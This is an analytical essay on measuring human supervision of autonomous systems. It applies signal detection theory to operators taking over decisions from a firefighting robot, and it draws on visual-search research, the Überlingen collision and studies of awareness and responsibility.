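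With one victim, slow smoke and a known fire source, the equation gives a moral sensitivity (M) of 0.29, close to the bottom of the scale. Yet the situation is morally sensitive by the researchers' definition, because an injured person's welfare depends on the decision. Perhaps the respondents were rating how dangerous the situation was or how hard the choice was. If the smoke was slow in the case of the worse decision, the operator's hit would count as a false alarm under the equation.

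The researchers needed a threshold to turn the predictions into a rule for dividing decisions. They had also asked the respondents how comfortable they would be with a robot making each decision, on a scale from −3 to +3, and comfort turned negative at a moral sensitivity of about 4.2. The researchers treated this as the appropriate threshold and set the two robots' own thresholds on either side of it, at 3.5 and 5.0. With the more autonomous robot, taking over a decision below 4.2 was an "inefficient" intervention, and leaving the robot a decision at or above 4.2 was a missed one. The less autonomous robot never kept a decision above 3.5, so every takeover from it was inefficient and participants couldn't score a hit, however perceptive they were.

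The researchers used the same predictions to run the robots and to judge the participants. An operator who noticed something morally important that the equation left out would therefore have got no credit for it. For example, the victims in the simulation included older people, but the equation for evacuation counts victims regardless of age. Taking over because a victim was old and frail would have counted as inefficient if M was below 4.2.

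### Moving the threshold

Near the threshold, a small difference in the situation can determine whether a takeover counts as a hit or a false alarm. With one victim, an unknown fire source and fast-spreading smoke, M is 4.24, and taking over from the more autonomous robot is a hit. If the smoke spreads at normal speed, M is 3.83, and taking over is a false alarm. In both cases, the operator may have taken over because an injured person was in a burning room and nobody knew where the fire had started.

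Suppose that this robot keeps ten decisions. The operator takes over four of them, with predicted sensitivities of 3.7, 3.9, 4.4 and 4.8, and leaves the other six to the robot, with sensitivities of 0.6, 1.6, 2.4, 3.0, 3.6 and 4.3. The results depend on where one puts the threshold for a needed intervention:

| Threshold | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Correct rejections | Hit rate | True discovery rate |
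|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 67% | 100% |
| 4.2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 67% | 50% |
| 4.6 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 100% | 25% |

The operator's actions are the same in every row. At the lowest threshold, the operator never intervenes unnecessarily but misses a third of the cases that matter. At the highest, most of the interventions are unnecessary, though the operator misses nothing. Lowering the threshold reclassifies false alarms as hits, but it also reclassifies correct rejections as misses.

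Verhagen and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold is subjective, because there is no absolute truth about when a robot should hand over a decision. They think changing it would probably not affect their results much, since they used it only to calculate how often participants behaved correctly. That may be true of their comparison between robots and explanations, but the threshold matters a lot for false alarms, which affect their control score only through the rate of correct behaviour.

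Disagreement among the respondents is a further difficulty, because a regression model predicts an average. A prediction of 4 could mean that everyone would choose 4, or that half would choose 2 and the other half 6. In the second case, an operator who takes over is siding with half of the respondents, and it seems wrong to call that an error of detection. This disagreement is a particular problem at the threshold of 4.2, because that is where the respondents were, on average, neither comfortable nor uncomfortable with leaving the decision to a robot.

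Researchers could deal with this by treating need as a matter of degree, as with repeated simulations of a collision. If 40% of respondents think a person should make a decision, taking it over would count as 0.4 of a hit and 0.6 of a false alarm. Alternatively, researchers could count only the cases on which nearly everyone agrees and report the rest separately. An operator who keeps taking over decisions that almost nobody considers morally sensitive may well have misunderstood the robot or the fire, whereas one whose false alarms all lie just below 4.2 may simply have stricter views than the average respondent about what a robot should decide.

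## Whether a missed intervention is worse than an unneeded one

An operator with strict views about what a robot may decide will raise more false alarms than other operators, but will probably miss fewer cases. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how bad each error is. Verhagen and colleagues worried less about false alarms because only hits and misses seemed crucial for keeping moral decisions with humans. Spelled out, the argument seems to be this:

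1. When the operator misses a needed intervention, the robot makes a moral decision.
2. When the operator raises a false alarm, a person makes the decision.
3. Control depends on who decides. People have control over a robot to the extent that people make the moral decisions.
4. Therefore misses reduce control and false alarms do not.

The argument about control has no premise about harm. If it is sound, a missed intervention reduces control even when it hurts nobody, and an unneeded one does not, even when it kills someone. Someone might also think missed interventions are worse simply because they usually do more harm, and that could be true even if the argument about control fails.

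### Who makes the decision

The first premise is true almost by definition, because an operator can only miss a case in which the robot has kept a morally sensitive decision. But a person may still have had a say in that decision. Suppose there is a victim in a burning building, and the robot has kept the choice between searching and fighting the fire. The operator notices this, sees that the robot is about to search the rooms anyway, agrees, and does not intervene. This counts as a miss, even though a person who knew about the victim considered the decision and could have changed it. The same miss would be recorded if the operator had been looking at another screen.

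One expert in the focus group gave a further reason to take misses seriously. If the operator is unaware that a situation is sensitive, the robot's design has failed to identify it and the operator has failed to correct that error. So a miss requires two failures, while a false alarm requires only the operator's, because the robot has classified the situation correctly. This is a good reason to think that the human and the robot together are under less control in a miss, but a weaker reason to think worse of the operator, since the robot also fails in every hit.

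The second premise is also true, but only to a point. After a false alarm, a person makes the decision, but it isn't a moral decision by the 2024 definition. Only moral decisions count toward human control under the third premise, so a false alarm doesn't increase it, even if it doesn't reduce it. An operator who intervenes more often gains control only through the additional hits.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which is doubtful. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example of someone who presses a button by reflex when a light goes on shows that a person can make a decision without meaningful control over it. They also allow that a system may track a designer's reasons, in which case the operator need not make the decision at all.

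A weaker premise is that, other things being equal, people have more control when they make the moral decisions themselves. This seems right, but it shows only that a miss reduces control in a way that a false alarm does not. A false alarm might still reduce control in some other way. The original, stronger premise also has an odd consequence, which is easiest to see with numbers.

### Three operators

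Suppose a robot keeps 1,000 decisions for itself but should have handed over 20 of them. Three operators each supervise all 1,000. Operator A is quick to intervene, B is reluctant, and C takes over every time.

| Operator | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | Hit rate | True discovery rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 2 | 98 | 882 | 90% | 15.5% | 10% |
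| B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 970 | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| C | 20 | 0 | 980 | 0 | 100% | 2% | 100% |

By hit rate, C is the best operator and B the worst. By true discovery rate, the order is exactly the reverse.

C doesn't distinguish decisions that need intervention from those that don't, and would have the same hit rate with the screen switched off. Yet C has perfect control if people have control to the extent that they make the moral decisions. One could accept this, since remote control is also a form of human control, but a measure that ranks C first doesn't measure supervision. C defeats the purpose of variable autonomy, which for Verhagen and colleagues includes sparing firefighters from exercising control more often than necessary.

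The true discovery rate has a different fault, which is that it varies with the robot's reliability even when the operator is equally perceptive. Suppose A moves to a less reliable robot, which should have handed over 200 of the 1,000 decisions. A still intervenes in 90% of the cases that need it and 10% of those that don't. A now has 180 hits and 80 false alarms, so the true discovery rate rises from 15.5% to 69%.

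The reason is that the true discovery rate depends on the base rate, the share of all cases in which an intervention is needed:

True discovery rate = *bH* / (*bH* + (1 − *b*)*F*)

Here *b* is the base rate, *H* the hit rate and *F* the false alarm rate. When *b* is small, harmless cases are so common that even a low false alarm rate produces more false alarms than hits. If one decision in a thousand needed an intervention, an outstanding operator with a hit rate of 99% and a false alarm rate of 1% would have a true discovery rate of only 9%. This partly explains why Waymo's test operators had a true discovery rate below 0.1% when only takeovers that prevented contact counted as needed.

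A fire brigade that buys a better robot should therefore expect its operators' true discovery rate to fall. If the brigade required a minimum rate, it would penalise them for the robot's improvement. The hit rate and the false alarm rate together are a better way to compare operators who supervise different robots or different fires, because neither changes with the base rate unless the operators change their behaviour.

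### Skill and readiness to intervene

With 18 hits to B's 10, A looks much more skilful. Signal detection theory gives a way to check this because it separates an observer's sensitivity (how well they can tell the two kinds of case apart) from their criterion (how much evidence they require before responding).

The standard model assumes that every case gives the operator an impression of how worrying it is. Harmless cases vary around a low average and cases that need an intervention vary around a higher one, both in bell curves of the same width. The operator intervenes whenever the impression is strong enough to pass the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

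d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. For A, d′ is 1.28 + 1.28, or about 2.6. For B, it is 0 + 2.32, or about 2.3. The formula gives no value for C because *z*(100%) is infinite. However, an operator who intervened at random in 99% of cases would have a d′ of zero.

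A and B are therefore almost equally good at recognising a problem. If B intervened as readily as A and raised 98 false alarms, the model predicts that B would make 17 hits, one fewer than A. The remaining difference may be due to chance, because only 20 cases need an intervention. With two more hits and no more false alarms, B's d′ would match A's.

A has almost ten times as many false alarms as B, which mainly shows that A requires less evidence before stepping in. It is no evidence that A understands the robot or the fire less well. A brigade could change how much evidence A requires with an instruction, whereas an operator with low sensitivity needs training, better information or a different job.

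### How likely a problem has to be

How much evidence should an operator require? Let *p* be the probability that an intervention is needed, given everything the operator can see. Let *c* be the cost of a false alarm and *m* the cost of a miss, each compared with handling the case correctly. If the operator intervenes, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*c*, because the intervention may turn out to be unneeded. If the operator does nothing, the expected cost is *pm*. Intervening is better when *pm* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which is the case when

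*p* > *c* / (*c* + *m*)

If a missed intervention is 100 times as bad as an unneeded one, intervening is the better choice once the probability that it is needed exceeds about 1%. This threshold is about 9% if a miss is ten times as bad, and 50% if the two errors are equally bad.

If a missed intervention is 100 times as bad as an unneeded one, an operator who is 98% sure that nothing is wrong should still step in. Nearly all such interventions will be false alarms, but each will be reasonable. This is probably the best defence of the two experts' relaxed attitude, although it is based on how much harm each kind of error does.

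We can use the same model to work out how much worse a miss must be than a false alarm to justify each operator's criterion. A case at A's criterion is equally typical of the harmless group and the group that needs an intervention, so the probability of a problem is the base rate, 2%. A case at B's criterion is about 15 times as typical of the group that needs an intervention, which raises the probability to about 23%. A's criterion is therefore ideal if a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, and B's if it is about three times as bad, even if neither operator made this comparison.

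One can also add up what each operator's errors cost over the 1,000 decisions. The unit here is the cost of one false alarm.

| Cost of one miss | Operator A | Operator B | Operator C | Someone who never intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 980 | 20 |
| 10 | 118 | 110 | 980 | 200 |
| 100 | 298 | 1,010 | 980 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,098 | 10,010 | 980 | 20,000 |

If the two errors are equally bad, B does no better than someone who never intervenes. A is better than B when a miss is more than 11 times as bad as a false alarm. C is the best of the three only when a miss is more than 441 times as bad, so even someone who cares only about the harm from errors should rarely agree with the ranking by hit rate. The table also makes C look better than it is, because it counts the 980th false alarm as no worse than the first, even though each one uses up some of the operator's time.

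### What people do when problems are rare

People don't usually calculate a threshold, and there is good evidence that they become more reluctant to report a problem when problems are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), participants looked for targets in pictures somewhat like airport baggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

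Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), replicated the result. Their participants looked for a tool among blurred photographs of toys, clothes, birds, fruit and vegetables. The researchers asked them to treat the task like airport security, where it was imperative not to miss anything dangerous. Ten of the 20 participants had no way of correcting a response, and these were their average results:

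| Share of pictures with a tool | Tools missed | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% |

The d′ calculated from these averages is 3.7 in all three rows, so the participants remained equally good at telling pictures with tools from pictures without them. They had become less willing to say that there was a tool, which produced more misses and fewer false alarms.

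The rarest condition had 1,000 pictures, 20 of them with a tool. At the error rates from the 50% condition, a participant would have made 18 hits and about 7 false alarms, for a true discovery rate of 72%. Participants actually averaged about 14 hits and less than one false alarm, for a true discovery rate of 96%. They made about six fewer false alarms but four more misses, so they did worse overall if a miss is more than about one and a half times as bad as a false alarm, even though their true discovery rate was higher.

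A more recent synthesis, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), suggests that this pattern is general. It combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each comparing how people searched for the same kind of target when it appeared in 1–30% of trials and when it appeared in 40–60%. The criterion was stricter for rare targets by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while the difference in sensitivity was small and not statistically significant. The true shift in criterion may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, a possible sign that studies with weak results remain unpublished. More than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons also lacked usable data. But these problems are unlikely to account for the whole effect.

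Experience doesn't seem to stop people from missing rare targets. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals, and Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that newly trained screeners missed rare targets too. The problem may be worse for extremely rare targets. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) used data from a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

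Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner suggested that people who keep finding nothing start to give up each search sooner. Fleck and Mitroff thought that people often notice the target but have already pressed the wrong key out of habit. When they let ten of their participants correct their previous response, the miss rates fell to 4%, 10% and 10%, and the remaining differences were not statistically significant, though with ten people a moderate effect could easily go undetected. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute the misses to drifting attention, based on a study of 60 participants.

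The explanation matters to fire brigades. A robot that can still change course gives a second chance to an operator who sees a victim a second after letting it continue, but this is of little use to an operator whose mind was elsewhere.

Caruso and colleagues found that the shift towards caution was larger when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. They also discuss experiments by Levari and colleagues in which people sorted items that varied along a continuum. When one category became rarer and people got no feedback, they began to include milder examples in it, the opposite of what happens in search.

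Supervising a firefighting robot involves both tasks. The operator searches the camera images for overlooked victims and is likely to miss them if they are rare. The operator also judges whether a situation is morally sensitive enough for a person to decide, which is more like sorting along a continuum. An operator who rarely encounters a serious case, and never learns whether their interventions were needed, might start to take over in milder and milder ones. Such an operator might therefore interfere more as the robot improves and serious cases become rarer.

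Reducing misses can also increase false alarms. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and his co-workers tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, including working in pairs and responding more slowly. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had more success scattering known test targets among the ordinary trials and giving feedback after each one. Participants missed fewer rare targets without becoming more willing to report a target, because the tests directed their attention to the relevant features. However, the benefit depended on how often the tests contained the same target, so a brigade would have to know in advance what its robots were likely to overlook.

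These findings support treating missed and unneeded interventions differently in training. If operators searching for overlooked victims are already slow to intervene because such victims are rare, a supervisor who complains about every false alarm makes them even slower.

### When overriding a machine is as dangerous as trusting it

All of this assumes that a false alarm does much less harm than a miss, but a collision between two aircraft shows that this isn't always true.

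On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo plane were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft by radio. At that height, it issues a "resolution advisory" about 35 seconds before a possible collision. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate their advisories so that one crew climbs and the other descends. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study by the US aviation regulator, reconstructs the last minute:

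- **21:34:49.** The air traffic controller in Zurich tells the Tupolev's crew to descend.
- **21:34:54.** The Tupolev's pilot in command orders the descent.
- **21:34:56.** TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew follows the advisory. On the Tupolev, a copilot with no assigned duties points out that it says "climb", and gets the answer "He is guiding us down."
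- **21:35:03.** The controller repeats the instruction to descend.
- **21:35:19.** The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller is busy with another aircraft.
- **21:35:27.** The copilot says again that the advisory is to climb.
- **21:35:32.** The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet.

All 71 people on board died, according to the *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) of the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation bureau.

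This was not strictly a false alarm. TCAS only advises, so the crew did not override a decision, and they had already decided to descend when the advisory came. But people did act on a human judgement instead of a correct automatic output. If control depended only on who decides, there would be nothing to criticise here, since one person gave the instruction and another chose to follow it.

Neither the controller nor the Tupolev's crew was in a good position to decide. The controller was working alone, moving between two screens ten feet apart, and the visual conflict warning and telephones were out of service for maintenance. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried three times to call him. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important tool and TCAS as an additional one. The investigators concluded that each crew had followed the procedures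 it had learned, and they listed the contradictory rules among the systemic causes.

Under the threshold formula, the advisory should normally have priority. Following a wrong advisory and overriding a correct one can both end in a collision. Because the two errors are about equally harmful, a crew should depart from an advisory only if it is more likely to be wrong than right. A contrary instruction from the controller is weak evidence that the advisory is wrong because, as the BFU pointed out, the system issues one only when the controller's separation of the aircraft has failed or is not working well enough. The crew also has hardly any time to check. The BFU stated in its report, as quoted by the aviation news outlet FlightGlobal, that the only procedure TCAS allows after an advisory is to follow it.

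Peter Ladkin, a professor who had written about the accident in 2002, objected to this in FlightGlobal. He argued that TCAS can fail when several aircraft are in conflict, and that a controller's verbal slip had led the Tupolev's crew to believe there was a third aircraft. He thought it would be wrong to force pilots to obey algorithms that nobody has shown to be correct. In terms of the formula, a pilot may sometimes have good reason to think an advisory is more than 50% likely to be wrong, and requiring pilots to always obey would then cause missed interventions.

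This is a fair objection to the rule, but it only partly excuses the decision. The slip was presumably the controller's remark about traffic at "2 o'clock", ahead and to the right, when the Boeing was coming from the left. Because that remark came 17 seconds after the advisory to climb, it cannot explain why the crew disregarded the advisory at first, though it may explain why they did not change their minds.

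SKYbrary's *A319 / PRM1, en-route, near Fribourg Switzerland, 2011* describes a case similar to Überlingen. An experienced crew began to climb as TCAS advised, then followed a controller's instruction to descend while the advisory was still active. Their small jet passed an airliner 50 feet away vertically and 0.6 nautical miles away horizontally. The investigators found no explanation for the crew's action.

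In a fire, an unneeded intervention can also be nearly as harmful as a missed one. Suppose the operator has ordered the robot to rescue a victim on the second floor. The robot comes to two equally short and safe corridors and chooses the left one. The choice between the corridors doesn't affect anyone, so the robot is right to make it. The operator takes over, compares the floor plans for two minutes and also chooses the left corridor. Although the decision was not a moral one, the victim could die because of the delay.

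Suppose, for illustration, that each minute of delay lowers the victim's chance of survival by 5 percentage points, and that failing to catch a bad choice of route lowers it by 20. A two-minute false alarm then lowers it by 10 points, so the operator should intervene only if the probability of a problem is above 33%. If the operator needs six minutes, a false alarm lowers it by 30 points, more than a miss does, and the threshold rises to 60%. In an empty building, the same six-minute delay might only lead to the loss of some furniture.

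### Cost and control

The relative harm of missed and unneeded interventions therefore changes from one fire to the next, and sometimes within the same fire. Control doesn't change in the same way. The operator who stopped the robot because of a faulty explosion sensor was in control and lost some time at most. If a victim had died because of the same delay, the false alarm would have done far more harm, but the operator would have had no less control.

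A missed intervention can reduce human control without causing harm. If the operator is looking away while the robot makes a moral decision, and the robot happens to choose what the operator would have chosen, nobody is worse off. But the operator had no influence on a decision that people wanted to reserve for a person.

Of the two experts, the one who worried only about failures to intervene may therefore have been thinking mainly of what could go wrong, rather than judging control. As a rule of thumb about consequences, the remark is sensible where delay does little harm, but dangerous in a cockpit with 35 seconds left.

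The argument about control does support a narrower asymmetry. When an operator misses a needed intervention through inattention, the miss is itself a loss of human control over a moral decision, even if the operator is otherwise excellent. An unneeded intervention takes no moral decision away from anyone, so it can reduce control only through the state of mind that produced it or its effect on what the operator does next.

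## Whether intervening keeps the operator aware and responsible

One of the two experts thought that unnecessary interventions don't matter as long as the operators who make them stay aware and responsible. On this view, how many unnecessary interventions matter depends on how often the operators who make them are aware and responsible.

Intervening might go together with awareness for two reasons. It may be a sign that the operator is already aware, since someone who hasn't been watching has little reason to act. It may also make the operator aware, since someone who takes over has to find out what is going on. When an operator who has followed the fire closely takes over, the takeover is a sign of awareness but adds little to it. An operator who panics and takes over before looking at the camera images isn't yet aware, but may become so by looking at them afterwards.

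### Intervening as a sign of awareness

Human factors researchers call an operator's grasp of what is going on "situation awareness". Its three levels are perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. An operator might perceive smoke in a corridor, comprehend that it is spreading fast, and project that it will reach a victim in five minutes.

How much a false alarm reveals about awareness depends on what unaware operators tend to do. Suppose that attentive operators intervene in 90% of the cases that need it and 4% of the cases that don't. Inattentive operators can't tell the cases apart, so they intervene equally often in both. If they are bored, they might intervene in 1% of all cases, and if they are nervous, in 36%. Suppose also that an operator is as likely to be attentive as inattentive. After one intervention, the probability that the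 operator was attentive is:

| Inattentive operators are | After a false alarm | After a hit |
|---|---|---|
| Bored | 80% | 99% |
| Nervous | 10% | 71% |

A hit, meaning a necessary intervention, is evidence that the operator was aware, whether the alternative is boredom or nervousness. A false alarm, meaning an unnecessary intervention, is fairly good evidence of awareness if the alternative is boredom, because a bored operator would probably have done nothing. If the alternative is nervousness, a false alarm is good evidence that the operator wasn't paying attention. Judging whether an operator who intervened unnecessarily was aware therefore requires knowing something about that operator.

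### Passive monitoring

Research on people who only watch gives some support to the claim that intervening produces awareness. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, studied why flight crews have difficulty taking over when automation fails. Crews may have lost some of their skill and also their situation awareness. Endsley and Kiris attribute the loss of awareness to the fact that people find it hard to stay vigilant, become complacent, and take in information passively, and that automation changes the feedback they get.

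In an experiment by Endsley and Kiris, an expert system (a program that imitates a specialist's decisions) automated a navigation task and then failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended largely on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause of the loss.

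If passive processing is the problem, an operator can avoid it without intervening. An operator who studies the camera images, decides that the robot should fight the fire, and sees that it is already doing so has processed the information actively and made a correct rejection. An operator may also intervene often while processing very little, for example by stopping the robot at every doorway out of habit.

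An experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether a period of manual work helps. Participants in a flight simulation managed fuel and did a manual tracking task, which means keeping a marker on target, while an automated system looked after the engines. They also had to notice when this automation failed. There were three 30-minute sessions, and the groups differed in what happened in the middle of the second:

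- In one group, everyone took over the engine task for 10 minutes and then gave it back to the automation.
- In another, only participants who had monitored the automation poorly up to then took over for 10 minutes.
- In the control groups, the engine task stayed automated throughout.

All groups were poor at detecting failures during the first 40 minutes of automation. The two groups that then took manual control for 10 minutes detected significantly more failures afterwards. Some of the improvement among the poor monitors could be due to chance, since people selected for a bad result often do better the next time. But this can't explain the improvement in the group where everyone took over.

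These manual periods resemble false alarms in that people took over for reasons unrelated to a fault in the machine. But the participants did the task for 10 minutes, which gave them practice at what they would later have to monitor, whereas an operator who overrules a robot may be finished in a few seconds. The participants also took over at times fixed in advance, so they got the benefit without having to misjudge anything.

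Later research varied the length and timing of the manual periods. *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency* describes repeated five-minute periods of manual control, separated by about 20 minutes of automation that was 30%, 60% or 90% reliable. According to *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), researchers had also begun to discuss levels of automation between fully manual and fully automatic, which keep operators involved by giving them a permanent share of the work. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2013) describes switching between manual and automatic control as a problematic long-term strategy because people incur a "hand-over" cost whenever they take, give up or resume manual control.

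None of this research directly tested unnecessary interventions. It supports giving operators regular manual work, and a fire brigade can provide that work without false alarms. For example, an operator could steer the robot by remote control for 10 minutes every hour, or the robot could hand over a few extra decisions to the operator.

Researchers could fairly easily use a simulated fire to test directly whether intervening unnecessarily makes operators more aware. At random harmless moments, they could ask some participants to take over the robot's decision while others keep watching. A minute later, they would pause the simulation and ask everyone about the fire. If the participants who took over gave better answers, that would show that intervening made them more aware. To test whether unnecessary interventions are a sign that the operator was already aware, researchers would have to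 pause just before an intervention, which they can't predict, or pause so often that some pauses happen to come just before one.

### Taking decisions back from a firefighting robot

The 2025 experiment by Verhagen and colleagues comes closer to a test, because participants decided for themselves when to intervene and the researchers had a rule for which interventions were needed. The 72 participants each worked with both the more and the less autonomous robot, for up to 15 minutes per robot, to find and rescue victims in 14 offices. The robots always explained the situation, the options, who would decide, and the predicted moral sensitivity. One group saw only this explanation, a second group also saw how much each feature of the fire contributed to the prediction, and a third group saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option.

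Twice during each task, the researchers paused the simulation and asked eight questions, four about the fire and four about the robot. They used the answers to calculate the cascade's scores for involvement and understanding of the robot. To measure operational control, they asked participants to rate how much control they felt they had exerted, including whether they felt short of time.

Participants' final scores for meaningful human control averaged 50.6% with the less autonomous robot and 46.9% with the more autonomous one, a small but statistically significant difference. The less autonomous robot gave people more decisions without their having to intervene, so this difference isn't a benefit of intervening.

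The explanations made no significant difference to the control score, but participants who saw possible consequences took decisions back more often than the others. The association between explanation and behaviour was weak, at 0.086 on a scale from 0 to 1.

When Verhagen and colleagues compared the explanations, they counted needed and unneeded takebacks together, but a chart in their paper shows how often participants took decisions back at different levels of predicted moral sensitivity. Seeing consequences increased takebacks at most levels, so it must have produced some extra unneeded ones. With the more autonomous robot, the increase was larger above a sensitivity of 4.1, roughly where takebacks started to count as needed.

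For the other two explanations, the researchers describe the trend as flat. If that holds over the whole range, these participants took back sensitive decisions about as often as harmless ones. Their hit rate would then roughly equal their false alarm rate, giving a d′ of about zero. They may have been paying attention to something that the equations for moral sensitivity leave out, but by the researchers' own standard, their interventions were little evidence that they had recognised a moral decision. Participants as a whole took back, on average, only 27% of the decisions that the more autonomous robot should have handed over, although some did far better than others.

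Interviews with 22 participants give some idea of the reasons for the takebacks. Some doubted the robot's abilities, while others thought that a person should control such decisions. One participant did not understand how the robot calculated sensitivity, so they judged case by case whether it should decide. This person was probably quite aware of the fire, and intervened because they didn't understand the robot. The tracing condition requires an understanding of both the fire and the robot.

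Many participants knew little about the two robots. Only 53% noticed any difference between them, even though one handed over nearly four times as many decisions as the other. Understanding of the robot also determined the final control score more often than any other part of the score, in 39% of cases.

Interaction determined the score in 19% of cases with the more autonomous robot and in 1.4% (about one participant) with the less autonomous one. The second figure is especially relevant to false alarms because every takeback from the less autonomous robot counted as unneeded. False alarms could lower the score in principle, but they almost never did, partly because this robot kept few decisions to take back and partly because most people's understanding or involvement was already worse than their interaction.

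Participants who saw consequences intervened slightly more, but their control scores weren't significantly higher. Awareness was so often the weakest part that one might expect more of it to raise the scores, so this is evidence against the claim that taking over produces much awareness. The evidence is weak, because the difference in interventions was small and these participants also saw a different explanation. Comparing individuals would be more informative. The researchers recorded each participant's takebacks and answers about the fire, but their published results don't show whether people with many false alarms answered worse or better than people with few.

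### Feeling responsible

The expert's condition also required operators to stay responsible. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) tested whether people feel more responsible when they intervene more. Twenty-four drivers in a simulator overtook slower traffic on a two-lane country road in a car that drove at a fixed speed and partly steered itself. To simulate a failure to detect a motorcyclist, the researchers made the car steer towards one without warning in every automated drive. The two would collide unless the driver intervened.

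The drivers used two ways of sharing the steering, in four drives each. With *haptic shared control*, the driver and the automation both apply force to the steering wheel continuously, and the driver can feel how the automation is steering. With *traded control*, the driver gets full control by turning the wheel with enough force, and the automation gradually takes it back after the driver has relaxed for more than a second. After every drive, the drivers rated how responsible they had felt on a scale from 1 to 10, along with things such as how safe and in control they had felt.

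George and colleagues expected drivers who took over more often to feel more responsible, because they had more influence on the car's path. They found no evidence of this, but one of their figures for responsibility may be a misprint. They report a slope of 0.182 with a p-value of 0.900, while a slope of almost the same size in the same table, −0.176, has a p-value of 0.167. If the p-value for responsibility is the misprint, the relationship may have been stronger than it appears. With only 24 drivers, the study could also have missed a moderate effect.

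The researchers didn't separate necessary from unnecessary takeovers either. In traded control, they counted a takeover whenever the driver pushed the wheel with more than a small threshold force, and in shared control, whenever the driver started to push against the automation. Each drive contained one failure that required the driver to act. Drivers could have made the other takeovers for reasons ranging from anxiety to a preference for driving closer to the middle of the lane.

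Still, comparing the two kinds of steering suggests that people can feel responsible without intervening often. Drivers took over much less often with traded control than with shared control, but they felt highly responsible with both. George and colleagues think that telling the drivers beforehand that they were responsible was enough. Drivers also reacted faster to the failure with shared control. However, shared control kept their hands busy all the time, which could explain both the faster reactions and the more frequent takeovers, so this result doesn't show that taking over often made drivers more alert.

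One driver said they felt less responsible after realising that the car could complete a manoeuvre without any input. If that reaction is common, operators who discover that their interventions were unnecessary may also start to feel less responsible, at least when they trust the robot.

Drivers' feelings of control were an even poorer guide to their ability. Those who reacted more slowly to the failure reported more control. This may be because a late reaction requires a larger correction, which feels more like being in charge. If so, a dramatic false alarm might give an operator a strong sense of control over a robot that was working properly.

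The experiment is also a chapter of Suryana's doctoral dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (2026). The dissertation's summary goes further than the article, concluding that driving data can capture some aspects of tracking but that "tracing cannot be inferred from behaviour alone". The experiment supports this conclusion only indirectly, because George and colleagues asked whether drivers felt responsible, which they acknowledge is different from whether one can trace the car's behaviour to a responsible person. They also tried a limited set of measures, such as steering force and reaction time, and others might predict responsibility better.

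The conclusion is still plausible, because tracing depends on what people understand, and two operators with identical records may understand the robot very differently. A brigade therefore has to ask an operator questions to find out whether the operator's false alarms meet the expert's condition.

In one of the short propositions that accompany the dissertation, Suryana makes the stronger claim that operators keep feeling responsible during automated driving only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. If he is right, responsible operators should raise more false alarms than others, because someone who constantly expects danger needs less evidence before stepping in. Suppressing those false alarms might then do harm if it also made operators feel safe, because they would feel less responsible.

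"Only" is probably too strong, since instructions seem to have helped in the simulator. But the drivers also knew the automation was unreliable and had a failure in every drive, so the experiment can't show that instructions would be enough in a car that almost never fails.

### What random interventions do to causal responsibility

People can feel responsible for something they had no influence on. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, therefore measure *causal* responsibility, a person's actual contribution to what the system does. They distinguish it from the duties of a person's role, from legal liability and from moral responsibility. Their main example is a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets while a human has the final say about each attack. For this type of system, the measure is

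Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

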